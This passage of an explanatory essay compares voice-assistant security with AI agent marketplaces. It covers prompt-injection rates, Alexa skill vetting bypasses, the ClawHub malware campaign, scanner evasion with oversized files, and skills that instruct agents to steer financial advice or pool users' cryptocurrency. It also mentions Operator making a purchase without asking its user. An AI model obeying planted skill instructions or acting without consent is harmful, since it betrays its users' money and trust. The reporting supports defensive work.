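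The comparison with ultrasound is weak, however, because the limits that kept ultrasound attacks in the laboratory don't apply to text. An attacker needed equipment near one particular speaker and could then reach only a short list of functions. With text, the attacker needs no equipment and can reach every agent that reads the page, which no improvement in lasers would make possible. If a million agents read a page with a planted instruction and only 0.2% obey, the lowest rate Khodayari and colleagues measured, then 2,000 agents obey a single sentence. The million is an invented figure, and it is easier to make an agent obey an instruction in a summary than to make it send money.

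The Burger King commercial is a better precedent. It was the crudest of the old attacks, just a person saying the wake phrase, but it was the one that strangers used on a large scale, because television reached so many smart speakers at once. The injections on the web are also crude and easy to spread, but their targets have mostly had nothing worth stealing. Google's researchers make a similar point about effort and reward, and expect both the number and the quality of attacks to grow as agents become more capable.

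Injection will therefore probably be more like spam than like ultrasonic attacks. Attempts will be constant and nearly all will fail, but a few will cause serious losses. Better models will lower the success rate, but more will be at stake as people connect agents to more accounts. The losses should appear first with agents that read strangers' text and can also spend money or send private data, such as those that handle email, shopping and payments. If such agents are common for several years and victims still report almost nothing, the sceptic will have been right, since missing money is much easier to notice than an inaudible command. Harmful instructions can also arrive in an add-on that the user chose to install, and the agent has more reason to trust those instructions.

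## What happened when outsiders could publish add-ons?

Amazon required an outside developer's voice skill to pass certification before listing it in its store. According to Lentzsch and colleagues, Amazon tested whether the skill matched its description. It also checked the sample phrases and the name, which could not use another company's brand without permission. A skill that used protected account data, such as the customer's address, needed a working link to a privacy policy. If the developer ran the skill on a server outside Amazon's cloud, Amazon sent that server some requests without a valid digital signature to confirm that it rejected them. That check stopped strangers from posing as Amazon, but it did not show what the developer's own code would do.

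Developers had to get a skill certified again if they changed its intents or sample phrases. They could change its server code without a new review, even though that code produced every answer Alexa read out.

### A skill from "Microsoft"

Lentzsch and colleagues tested Amazon's vetting by submitting their own skills. They opened developer accounts in the names of Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, and Amazon published skills under all four. It blocked a skill under the name Philips as a possible trademark infringement. The researchers attributed the difference to manual vetting by different employees, one of whom happened to notice the problem.

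A false company name would help an attacker most in a skill that asks customers to link an account. Someone who sees a skill published under the name Ring, a company that makes video doorbells, may well type in their Ring password.

The researchers also published a trip planner that asked for no personal details during certification. After Amazon approved it, they changed the code on the server so that the skill asked for the user's phone number, supposedly to text them the itinerary. The change worked because the original submission had included an intent for phone numbers, though nothing in the approved dialogue led to it.

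A developer could also avoid Alexa's permission system, which required the customer's consent and a privacy policy, by having the skill ask for personal information aloud. The researchers found 169 working skills in the US store that asked users directly for names, locations, phone numbers or email addresses. About 60% of them had no privacy policy. Most were games and quizzes, and the researchers thought they were probably harmless.

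Across the seven national stores, only 24.2% of listings linked to a privacy policy, but Amazon required one only from skills that requested certain permissions. A skill that tells jokes, for example, may collect no data. Of the 1,423 American skills that needed a policy, 90% linked to a real one. However, 23.3% of the policies that the researchers compared with the skills' permissions did not cover all the data the skill requested.

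### The rule that reviewers seemed to follow

Amazon rejected the criticism. A spokesperson told Threatpost (2021) that the company reviewed security during certification, continually monitored live skills, and blocked or quickly deactivated any offending ones it found.

Other researchers had already found that certification was lenient. In 2020, Cheng and colleagues built many test skills to learn how certification worked. Some asked for the user's name in their first exchange without declaring any permission. Amazon certified them even though this broke its written rules.

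In *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024) submitted a skill called Mascot Box, which asked for the user's phone number and then said something sweet. Amazon rejected it because the number had nothing to do with the skill's function. They then changed it to ask for the user's full name and reply with "Hello" and the name, and Amazon approved it. Amazon also approved a skill that asked for a phone number or email address in order to send a sweet message there. Reviewers apparently cared much more about whether the request made sense for the skill than whether the developer had declared it.

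That rule is reasonable for judging honest developers, but a dishonest one can easily satisfy it. Le and colleagues wrote a number-guessing game, which needs an intent that accepts numbers. After approval, its developer could use the same intent to collect phone numbers. A reviewer might have noticed the unused phone-number intent in the trip planner, but the guessing game contained nothing suspicious.

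Le and colleagues also found that Amazon monitored skills after certification, as it had said. Amazon tested recently certified skills from time to time and removed those that behaved suspiciously. But the tests followed patterns, so a developer could recognise them and make a skill behave well for Amazon and differently for customers. The researchers' own test skills changed their behaviour without Amazon detecting it. Among 637 published skills that asked for personal information, the researchers classed 141 as suspicious because they had neither the proper permission nor a function that explained the request. The researchers could not see what the developers did with the answers.

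### Names that sound alike

From mid-2017, Alexa enabled a skill automatically when someone said its name, and names did not have to be unique. In the US store, 9,948 skills shared a name with another skill. There were 81 skills called "space facts", and Alexa chose which one to open.

Researchers realised that an attacker could exploit this by name-squatting, or registering a name close to an established skill's. One team used names with the same pronunciation. Lentzsch and colleagues give the example of "lincoln way", a real skill, and "lincoln weigh", a fictitious malicious one that might help an attacker unlock someone's car. Another team exploited Alexa's preference for the longest matching name. If the real skill were called "daily quotes", an attacker could register "daily quotes please" and intercept requests from users who said "please".

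Both methods worked in demonstrations, so Lentzsch and colleagues looked for real attacks that used them. They compared skill names in the US store by sound and spelling and found 338 very similar pairs. After they removed by hand the pairs that sounded different when spoken, 85 remained. In several of these, one developer had registered two spellings of the same name, such as "Sat Sri Akaal" and "Sat Shri Akaal", probably to make sure that Alexa found the skill. Others were competing skills with the same harmless purpose. The researchers found no systematic malicious name-squatting.

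The researchers point out that Amazon may have introduced countermeasures after the earlier research, which would have left less to find. Name-squatting was also unreliable. When two names differed in spelling, Alexa usually opened the correctly spelled one, and an established skill would normally already have that name. When the names were identical, the outcome was harder for an attacker to predict, since Amazon did not disclose how Alexa selected a skill. The researchers published two skills under one name, and Alexa opened the newer one, which asked for more information. It still did so after 12 volunteers rated the older skill.

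### Malware on ClawHub

OpenClaw's users get many of their agent skills from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. In early February 2026, within weeks of OpenClaw's launch, several security companies reported that criminals were also using ClawHub.

The best-known report is Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026). Koi is a security company, and its researcher Oren Yomtov examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent. They identified 341 as malicious, and Yomtov checked every finding. All but six came from what appeared to be a single campaign, and its skills worked in nearly the same way:

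1. The user finds a skill that promises, say, summaries of YouTube videos. Its documentation looks professional.
2. A section headed "Prerequisites" states that the skill needs another program to function.
3. On a Mac, the instructions lead to a web page with a command to paste into the terminal. Part of the command is encoded, so a reader cannot easily see that it fetches a script from the attacker's server.
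4. The script downloads a program, clears the file markings that could trigger a macOS security warning, and runs it.

Koi identified the program as a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a different program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not open.

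The attackers disguised 111 of the skills as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities. More than two dozen had names such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", which would catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own software. Lentzsch and colleagues had looked for a spoken version of this malicious name-squatting among Alexa's skills and had not found it.

The six other skills used different methods. Two searched a prediction market as advertised, but a command about 180 lines into the code gave the attacker control of the computer. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the attacker the agent's settings file, where people store the keys to their online services.

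By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700. The malicious share had therefore fallen:

`341 / 2,857 ≈ 11.9%`

`824 / 10,700 ≈ 7.7%`

Koi sells protection against this kind of attack, but it published the skills' names and digital fingerprints of the malware so others could check its work. Its figures count skills, not infected computers. Researchers at Snyk, another security company, saw malicious skills with large download counts, but warned that attackers can inflate those counts. The number of people who lost passwords or money is unknown. Koi established that ClawHub was distributing working malware on a scale that no audit of Alexa's store had reported.

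### Five skills that passed the scanners

The February reports led ClawHub to scan its skills automatically. It began using VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus programs, and a scanner of its own called ClawScan, and it blocked downloads of skills that they labelled malicious. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined how well this worked between February and May. In June it reported five malicious skills that remained available. (Palo Alto Networks lists Koi's software among its own products, so Unit 42 and Koi are not independent of each other.)

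Two skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a service that provides charts for traders. An account published them on 17 May, using the same method that more than 300 skills had used in February: a missing prerequisite, a web page and an encoded command that installed a password stealer. By mid-May, the scanners had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

A third skill, omnicogg, hid the same kind of command at the start of a text file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal reported this file as clean. The security company JFrog had publicly described the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

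The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the developer's server before answering any financial question, and always to use the links that earned the developer a commission. The advice would look to the user like the agent's own judgement.

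The other, letssendit, had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the developer's wallet to launch a new token. The developer could buy the token first at the lowest price, then sell after the agents' activity had made it look popular.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. In June it began working with the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose analysis tool now runs on every skill.

An antivirus program is poorly suited to a skill like money-radar, because the harmful part is a sentence about which links to use. Money-radar also shares a weakness with Alexa's trip planner, because its developer could change the product list after users had installed the skill, without publishing a new version for ClawHub to scan. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Snyk researchers, estimates that 2.9% of ClawHub's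 skills fetched instructions or code from outside addresses that could control the agent. One of these skills, for a social network for agents called Moltbook, told agents to check regularly for new versions of its instructions and download them. Snyk found no malicious instructions in the skill, but noted that Moltbook's operator could have used these updates to take over the agents of Moltbook's 1.5 million users.

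### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious

Published estimates of how many agent skills are dangerous range from about one in a thousand to almost half. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted.

The claim that a quarter of skills are vulnerable comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025, before ClawHub's boom. The researchers' software found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills, and they estimated the true figure at between 23% and 30%. But they counted malware, careless programming, and anything that could enable harm, even if nobody intended it, as vulnerabilities. A skill could count because it did not specify which version of another program it needed, which would let an attacker slip in a malicious update. That is poor practice,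 but it is also common in ordinary software.

Liu and colleagues also found more serious patterns in 5.2% of the skills, such as deliberately obscured code or instructions hidden from the user. They say these patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but they did not confirm it for each skill.

The highest figure comes from *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the ClawHub marketplace's scanners had flagged 46.8% of its skills as suspicious by March 2026. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues doubted that nearly half the skills could be malicious. The equivalent figures at two other marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, were 23% and 6%. Each marketplace uses different scanners, so the gap may reflect differences in the scanners more than in the skills.

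Holzbauer and colleagues ran five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh to see how much their results agreed. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but all five flagged only 33. Most of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner.

Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer than flagged ones, because someone has to read each skill to confirm that it is malicious. Snyk researchers scanned 3,984 skills and found a critical security problem in 534, or 13.4%. They confirmed at least 76 skills as malicious, but did not have time to review every skill their scanner had flagged. That may explain much of the gap between their figure and Koi's 341, since both teams examined ClawHub in the same few weeks.

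In June, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé searched about 134,000 skills on three marketplaces, including ClawHub (*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, 2026). They set their detector to raise few false alarms. Human reviewers then checked 359 flagged skills and confirmed that 131 were malicious. Of those, 82 posed as something harmless, and most of the 82 had evaded the existing scanners that the researchers tried. The total of 131 is also a minimum, partly because the researchers concentrated on harmful instructions and mostly left harmful programs to others.

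| What the researchers counted | Result | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, including careless code (Liu and colleagues) | 26.1% of 31,132 | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 |
| Flagged as suspicious by the marketplace's scanners (Holzbauer and colleagues) | 46.8% | ClawHub, March 2026 |
| Confirmed malicious (Koi) | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) | ClawHub, February 2026 |
| Confirmed malicious, minimum (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues) | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) | Mostly ClawHub, February 2026 |
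| Confirmed malicious, minimum (Etteib and colleagues) | 131 of about 134,000 (0.1%) | Three marketplaces, June 2026 |

The confirmed counts are the best evidence that criminals use these stores, but they don't reliably show how likely a given skill is to be malicious today. Koi's 11.9% figure comes from a few weeks when one campaign had added many malicious skills to a small store, and the marketplace later removed or labelled them.

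### What the source code explains

Scanners usually examine a skill by itself, although many skills belong to a larger software project. A skill that reads passwords, for example, looks alarming on its own but not as part of a password manager.

Holzbauer and colleagues therefore took skills that two scanners had both rated as serious risks and examined their repositories, the public folders where projects keep their code and documentation. They used a language model to judge whether each skill fitted its project and whether the project looked malicious. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspect.

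That 0.52% and ClawHub's 46.8% describe different sets of skills. ClawHub hosts its skills itself and does not link them to a repository, so the researchers could not test them this way and had to leave them out. Most of the confirmed malware was among these excluded skills, so the 0.52% does not show that ClawHub had almost no malware.

The 0.52% is also less certain than two decimal places suggest. As a check, two researchers read 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. But if 15% of the repositories had been malicious, there would still have been about a 5% chance of drawing 18 clean ones:

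`0.85^18 ≈ 0.05`

The check is therefore evidence that most flags are false alarms, but it can't establish that 99.5% of them are. An attacker could also build a respectable-looking repository around a malicious skill. But the method costs about a cent per skill, so a marketplace could easily afford to add it to its scanning.

The same researchers found a risk unrelated to a skill's contents. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory send people to GitHub repositories. If a repository's owner renames their account, a stranger can sometimes register the old name and put something else at the same address. This was possible for 121 skills in seven repositories, one of them with 2,032 recorded downloads. The researchers registered the abandoned names themselves to keep attackers out. ClawHub did not have this problem because it distributes the files directly.

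### The stores in the second half of 2026

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, September 2026) reported that ClawHub had grown from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June. 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, so few people seem to be checking them.

By then three scanners covered nearly the whole store: one based on a language model, one that searches the code for known patterns, and VirusTotal. They gave conflicting verdicts on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that all three had assessed, and all three flagged only 446. Of the skills it flagged, the language-model scanner labelled 22,862 "suspicious" and only one "malicious".

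VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills in Holzbauer and colleagues' data from around March, but by June it labeled only about 8% of skills suspicious or malicious. The store's contents may have improved, or the scanner may have changed how it labels skills, so the shares flagged in different seasons are hard to compare.

To test the scanners, Xiong and Zhang had two people judge whether each of 180 skills raised a concern that deserved human review, without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that deserved review, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern-matching scanner 22%. About a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged also deserved review. These percentages may not hold for the whole store, because the researchers could sample from only the 276 skills they could match exactly to an archived copy from March.

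*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) gives a less alarming picture of malicious skills. In July and August, the researchers scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com, leaving out the most popular and the unused ones. Their software classified 5.4% as malicious or suspicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly offensive tools, such as hacking software that a security tester might want. When the researchers read 140 randomly chosen skills that the software had classified as benign, they found no missed threats.

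This result need not contradict Xiong and Zhang's, because the two teams asked different questions. Pandey and colleagues were looking for malicious skills, which are rarer than skills that deserve a review. A skill that handles passwords carelessly, for example, deserves a review even if its author means well.

They were more worried about how much honest skills can do. Half of the skills they scanned showed signs that they could run system commands, and 13% showed signs that they could reach passwords or keys. A skill's author may list the tools it uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills whose details the software could read had such a list. The list doesn't restrict the skill, and at least one major agent stops asking for approval before using the listed tools. Alexa's permission system had gaps, but it at least required the customer's consent before Amazon shared the address on the account.

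Pandey and colleagues also found no documented requirement that anyone review a skill before it appears on ClawHub. The marketplace has added several scanners since February, but a new skill can apparently still be listed before it is checked.

### Why thieves ignored Alexa's store

Researchers repeatedly beat Amazon's vetting. Besides the skills already described, Threatpost mentions one from 2018 that could eavesdrop on users and transcribe what they said, and a 2019 demonstration of skills that could eavesdrop and trick people into giving up passwords. The researchers called Amazon's fixes for the 2019 attack "comically ineffective". If academics could get such skills into the store for years, criminals could have too, yet nobody found a campaign like the one on ClawHub.

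The most convincing explanation is that a malicious voice skill could reach very little. It ran on its developer's server and received only an intent and its slots, not raw audio. A thief could make Alexa say something misleading, but then had to persuade a person to say something valuable, such as a password, in a form that speech recognition could handle. That might work on a few people, since each would have to open the skill, believe it and reply.

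An agent skill has none of these limits. Its instructions and code run with the user's access rights, often on a computer that holds the user's files, browser and saved passwords. Once Atomic Stealer is running, it can copy all of them without any input from the user. The attackers didn't have to write this malware because it was already available to rent, and ClawHub gave them a new way to deliver it.

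Attacks through other kinds of add-on fit this explanation. Koi had seen similar attacks on npm and PyPI, two public collections of code that programmers install on their own machines. Browser extensions are an intermediate case, because they run in a sandbox that keeps them away from most of the computer. Liu and colleagues cite research that found 4,410 Chrome extensions stealing people's search queries. The sandbox did not protect the queries because they were inside it, and isolation protects data only to the extent that it keeps add-ons away from that data.

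Another possible explanation is that attackers choose targets by how much money they can steal, whatever the software's design. Amazon had sold at least 100 million Alexa devices (NC State, 2021), so there were enough potential victims. But with more than 100,000 skills available, a new one would probably get few users, and few owners spent money through their speakers. OpenClaw appealed to people who experiment with new software, and the attackers evidently expected many of them to hold cryptocurrency, which is easy to steal and hard to recover.

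This is probably part of the answer, but it is difficult to separate from access. Many Alexa owners also had cryptocurrency or a bank account, but a skill couldn't get at them. The 57 fake YouTube tools also suggest that the attackers targeted anyone with passwords on their computer, not only traders. A marketplace for agents that run in a tightly isolated environment would be a clearer test. If thieves stayed away even when the users were rich, that would be strong evidence that access matters.

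Perhaps voice skills did more harm than anyone noticed, even though researchers examined many of them. According to Pandey and colleagues, one team ran 30,801 voice skills in 2020 to see what data they asked for, and another study of declared and actual behaviour covered 199,295 Alexa artifacts. But a voice skill's code stayed on its developer's server, so outsiders could only talk to the skill and listen to its answers, and a dishonest developer could switch the bad behaviour on later. An agent skill arrives as files that anyone can download and inspect, so Koi could examine an entire store.

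Victims would also have struggled to notice. Someone who gave a quiz game their phone number and later received scam calls would have had no reason to connect the two. Some of the 141 suspicious skills that Le and colleagues found may well have misused people's data. The record therefore supports the claim that voice skills caused little known harm, and large thefts of passwords or money probably didn't happen, but a good deal of data collection could have gone unnoticed.

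Amazon's vetting may also have helped more than the audits suggest, because even weak vetting can discourage an attacker who depends on volume. Its reviewers were inconsistent, but they tried out skills before publication and would probably have noticed hundreds of nearly identical ones that told users to install a program. In February, ClawHub had little to stop someone from publishing skills that way.

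Vetting explains only part of the difference, because attackers also had more money to gain on ClawHub. When ClawHub added scanners, attackers responded with new servers, oversized files and schemes that contained no malware. They kept trying because a single successful skill could still pay well. Getting past the reviewers at Alexa's store was easier, but it earned attackers almost nothing.

By 2021, audits of Alexa's store had given reason to expect that dishonest developers would get past reviewers and change their products after approval. Both have since happened with agents. Weak vetting became intolerable as soon as add-ons could reach people's files, though the lack of real attacks might have made it seem tolerable in 2021. It may now be intolerable for Alexa too, because Alexa+ shares conversations with skills, and a dishonest developer could learn from them what an older skill would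 have had to ask for.

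## Who listened to the recordings, and who sees what agents see?

Amazon kept its customers' recordings from the developers of voice skills, but some of its own workers listened to them. In 2019 reporters revealed that Amazon, Google and Apple used human review, in which employees or contractors check samples of what an assistant has recorded. The companies described this as ordinary quality control, and it largely was, but the samples included conversations that nobody had meant to record.

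### What reporters found in 2019

According to Bloomberg Law's *Is Anyone Listening to You on Alexa?* (11 April 2019), thousands of people around the world helped improve Alexa by listening to recordings from Echo owners' homes and offices, transcribing them and adding notes for the software to learn from.

Bloomberg's sources found the job mostly boring. Futurism reported that they sometimes shared clips in internal chat rooms, because a clip was funny or to relieve stress after a disturbing one. Two of them had heard what sounded like a sexual assault, and said that when they asked what to do, Amazon told them it was not the company's job to interfere. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings.

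Amazon told Newcomb (2019), in *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I*, that it used very few recordings and that the reviewers could not identify the customers. But Bloomberg's story, carried by Arkansas Online (2019), described a screenshot of the reviewers' software that showed an account number, the device's serial number and the customer's first name, though no surname or address. Two weeks later, Price (2019) added in an update to *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* that some team members could see customers' geographic coordinates and could find a home address by typing them into mapping software.

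Customers could change a setting to stop Amazon from using their recordings to develop new features. Newcomb presented this setting as a complete opt-out, but Amazon said reviewers might still analyse the recordings of people who used it. Since at least 2019, Amazon has told customers in its FAQs that people review "an extremely small sample of requests", according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

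The Bloomberg story led the Belgian public broadcaster VRT to someone who worked for a Google subcontractor. Its journalists listened to more than a thousand Google Assistant clips for VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, published that July. People had made most of the clips on purpose, but in 153 of them nobody had said the wake phrase. Those included bedroom conversations, heated arguments and business calls. One reviewer described hearing a woman in obvious distress and having no clear guidelines on what to do.

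Google had replaced users' names with serial numbers, but this gave little protection when a person said an address aloud. VRT used such details to find several users and play them their recordings. One couple recognised their son and grandchild. The reviewers could also identify people, often without trying, because they had to look up unfamiliar names on Google or Facebook to spell them correctly.

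Google told users in its terms that it recorded and stored their requests, but not that people might listen to them. In a Dutch promotional video, its employees had assured viewers that nobody was eavesdropping on them. Google's first response, *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*, was largely about the leak. In it, Google promised to act against the reviewer responsible, and said that its language experts checked only about 0.2% of clips and were told not to transcribe background conversations.

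By September Google was apologising. It said in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* that it had paused transcription worldwide and would transcribe audio only from people who had reconfirmed that they wanted Google to store it. It also promised to delete most stored audio after a few months. The following year, Android Central's *Humans can review your Google assistant recordings again* reported that transcription had resumed for people who opted in.

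The Guardian published its story about Siri on 26 July. An anonymous whistleblower said that Apple's contractors regularly overheard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, as Silicon Republic reported. The sound of a zip, the word "Syria" or raising an Apple Watch at a certain angle could activate Siri. VentureBeat noted that a watch activated this way recorded for 30 seconds, much longer than most of the accidental clips in the laboratory tests.

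Another former contractor described more routine work in IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*. This contractor graded more than 1,000 clips a shift, most of them ordinary commands lasting a few seconds, with occasional personal details. Both accounts can be true, because even if only 1% of clips were hypothetically private conversations, a contractor grading 1,000 clips would hear ten a shift.

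Apple suspended the programme within about a week and apologised on 28 August. In *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), Apple promised to stop keeping audio by default, to let only its own employees listen, and to limit listening to users who opted in. It also said it would try to delete accidental recordings. Apple had not previously asked users to opt in, though it stored their requests under a random identifier rather than their names. It continued to use computer-generated transcripts from all users. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the opt-in arrived with iOS 13.2, an iPhone software update.

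### Why accidental recordings reach a reviewer

Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with correct transcripts, which somebody has to write. Richard Ford, chief scientist at the security company Forcepoint, told Newcomb that the best recordings come from real use, with barking dogs and people who change their minds mid-sentence. A company could pay volunteers instead, but Ford doubted that their recordings would be as realistic. The need for realistic recordings is a good reason for human review, but it doesn't justify leaving that review out of the terms.

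Accidental recordings are especially useful for training a speaker to wake only when it is addressed. The speaker failed to detect these errors itself, so a person has to listen to the clips and mark them as not meant for the device, as Apple's graders did for Siri. Engineers can then use the marked clips to make detection more accurate. Reducing accidental recordings of private conversations may therefore require someone to listen to a few of them.

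This helps to explain why VRT heard so many accidental recordings. The 153 clips were about 15% of those it heard, but VRT reported that Google sent reviewers the commands its software had found difficult, so that share is a poor guide to how often Google's devices woke by accident. In the Alexa lawsuit, Judge Robert Lasnik put accidental activations at about 1% of recordings. Nobody outside Google knows its rate, but if it was similar, accidental clips were around 15 times as common among those VRT heard as among all Google's recordings.

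The companies' own figure of 0.2% also sounds smaller than it is. The volunteers who shared their Alexa histories with researchers gave about 18 commands on each day they used the device. For someone who did that every day, with a company that sampled evenly,

`18 × 365 × 0.002 ≈ 13 clips a year`

would reach a reviewer. A reviewer would hear a tiny part of what this person said, but over a few years almost every regular user would have had a few clips reviewed.

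### What the lawsuits established

The lawsuit against Google began in July 2019, the same month as the VRT report. The plaintiffs alleged that devices with Google Assistant had recorded people who had not said the wake phrase or pressed a button, and that Google had passed recordings to contractors without permission. Google denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $68 million.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave the settlement final approval on 13 October 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people had filed claims. Buyers of Google's devices should receive roughly $18 to $56 each, and people whom the Assistant recorded by accident should receive about $2 to $10. The lawyers get $22.7 million in fees. Nobody could be paid until the court entered a formal judgment, which it had not done when the article appeared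 on 19 October.

An earlier ruling helps explain the gap between the two groups' payments. In 2022 the court allowed buyers to sue as a class for breach of contract and unfair competition, but refused to certify a class of people who had been recorded by accident or a class of people whose recordings had gone to human reviewers. The people with the most obvious privacy complaint therefore had a weaker position in court than the buyers.

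Apple had agreed to a similar $95 million settlement in December 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Apple did not admit wrongdoing, and neither case went to trial.

In the Alexa case, Lasnik ruled in July 2025 that people who had registered an Alexa device could sue Amazon as a class under Washington State's consumer protection law. He refused to certify a class of people who lived with a device someone else had registered. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) explains that these people had offered no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each of them. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025) reported that Amazon had asked an appeals court to review the class he certified.

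On 31 March 2026 Lasnik dismissed the consumer protection claim altogether. He found that Amazon had told customers about accidental activations when they registered. He assumed for the sake of argument that for some years Amazon had misled customers about keeping and reviewing those recordings, and that it had not always deleted audio on request. But the plaintiffs could not show that this had harmed them. Amazon produced undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed the accidental recordings from their accounts, and none of them claimed to have tried to delete a recording.

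The plaintiffs also had no evidence that they had read Amazon's privacy disclosures, so Lasnik ruled that any misleading passage there could not have caused their losses. This test is hard for privacy claims to pass because so few people read such documents.

The judge let three people who had not registered a device proceed with wiretapping claims over accidental recordings. In his view, anyone who deliberately speaks to Alexa consents to the recording, because the device cannot work without one. After a misactivation, though, Alexa records people who were talking to each other and using no technology. One of the three, Lorlie Tesoriero, can sue under Washington law only over recordings made before the lawsuit began in 2021, because by suing she showed that she knew about accidental recordings, and she went on living with the device.

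Amazon sold the devices knowing that about one recording in a hundred would be a mistake. A jury or judge would still have to decide whether that means it recorded these people intentionally. In April the other plaintiffs asked Lasnik to restore the class claim. Amazon objected on 15 May, which is the latest entry in Law360's timeline of the case, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

### Did the recordings feed advertising?

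Many people believe that their phone or speaker listens to private conversations to choose advertisements. The plaintiffs in the Google case made a similar claim, that Google had used accidental recordings to target advertising at them. Google denied wrongdoing, and the settlement left the question undecided. Apple said in its 2019 apology that it never sells Siri data or uses it to build a marketing profile.

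The position is different for deliberate requests to Alexa. In *Gray v. Amazon*, customers objected to Amazon's "use of Alexa-captured voice data for advertising purposes". A federal court dismissed the case in 2023 because Amazon's policies had openly allowed for the practice, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2024. Amazon's privacy notice, as Lasnik quotes it, also covers "customizing future shopping for you", so someone who asks Alexa about running shoes has little reason to be surprised by an advertisement for them.

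The evidence is much weaker for accidental recordings. According to Law360, Amazon argued in November 2024 that years of exchanging evidence had shown it never exploited such audio. Amazon had an obvious interest in saying so, but the plaintiffs had seen its internal documents by then, and Lasnik's ruling mentions no proof of advertising based on accidental recordings.

An advertisement that appears soon after a conversation is weak evidence that a speaker was listening, because the advertiser may know about a related search or purchase, and people forget the many advertisements that match nothing they said. A better test would set up several speakers with new accounts that have identical histories. Researchers could talk about a product near one speaker without using the wake word, ask another about it directly, and leave a third in silence. If only the direct question changed the advertisements,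 the company would be using requests but not overheard talk.

Reporters and courts have established that people listened to some recordings, that some of those recordings were accidental, and that Amazon reserved the right to use voice requests in advertising. The claim that companies used accidental recordings for advertising remains an allegation.

### Footage from Meta's glasses

In February 2026 the newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported much the same practice with video. Workers in Nairobi, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, were labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train Meta's AI to recognise what it was shown. They had seen people undressing, having sex and using the toilet, as well as bank cards that wearers had filmed by accident. Some workers also read transcripts to check whether the assistant had answered correctly, as Apple's contractors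 had done for Siri.

*Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) quotes one worker as saying of the people in the videos, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." In at least one case, a pair of glasses on a bedside table filmed the wearer's partner, who had never agreed to it.

Meta said that it sometimes used contractors to review what people shared with its AI, that its privacy policy disclosed this, and that it filtered the material first. But The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* reports that the automatic blurring sometimes missed faces, especially in difficult light, which is common in bedrooms. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* says the footage was not anonymised at all. The Decoder's version is probably more accurate, since it relies on a former Meta employee's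 description of how the blurring failed.

It is less clear what the wearers had agreed to. Gioino says the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder reports that Meta keeps voice recordings for product improvement only with consent. It also reports that wearers who use the assistant cannot turn off the processing of their speech, images and sometimes video, and that Meta may share this data with other companies. A wearer could easily have thought the promise about voice recordings also covered the camera.

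On 4 March two customers filed a class action accusing Meta of false advertising, because it had marketed the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". The UK's data protection regulator asked Meta for information, and Kenya's opened an investigation. Meta ended its contract with Sama, and on 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a Kenyan labour organiser, accused Meta of punishing the workers for talking to journalists.

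In 2019, Google also treated its leak as a security breach, but it then changed its settings. Replacing a contractor changes who watches the footage but doesn't help the person in the bedside-table video.

### What a reviewer could see of an agent's work

Agents share the cause of these failures, because their makers also learn from mistakes in real use and somebody has to decide what went wrong. But reviewing an agent's mistake takes much more material than reviewing a misheard request for an alarm. To find out why Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs without asking, an engineer would need the full record of the task, including screenshots that could show his address, his grocery account and the checkout page.

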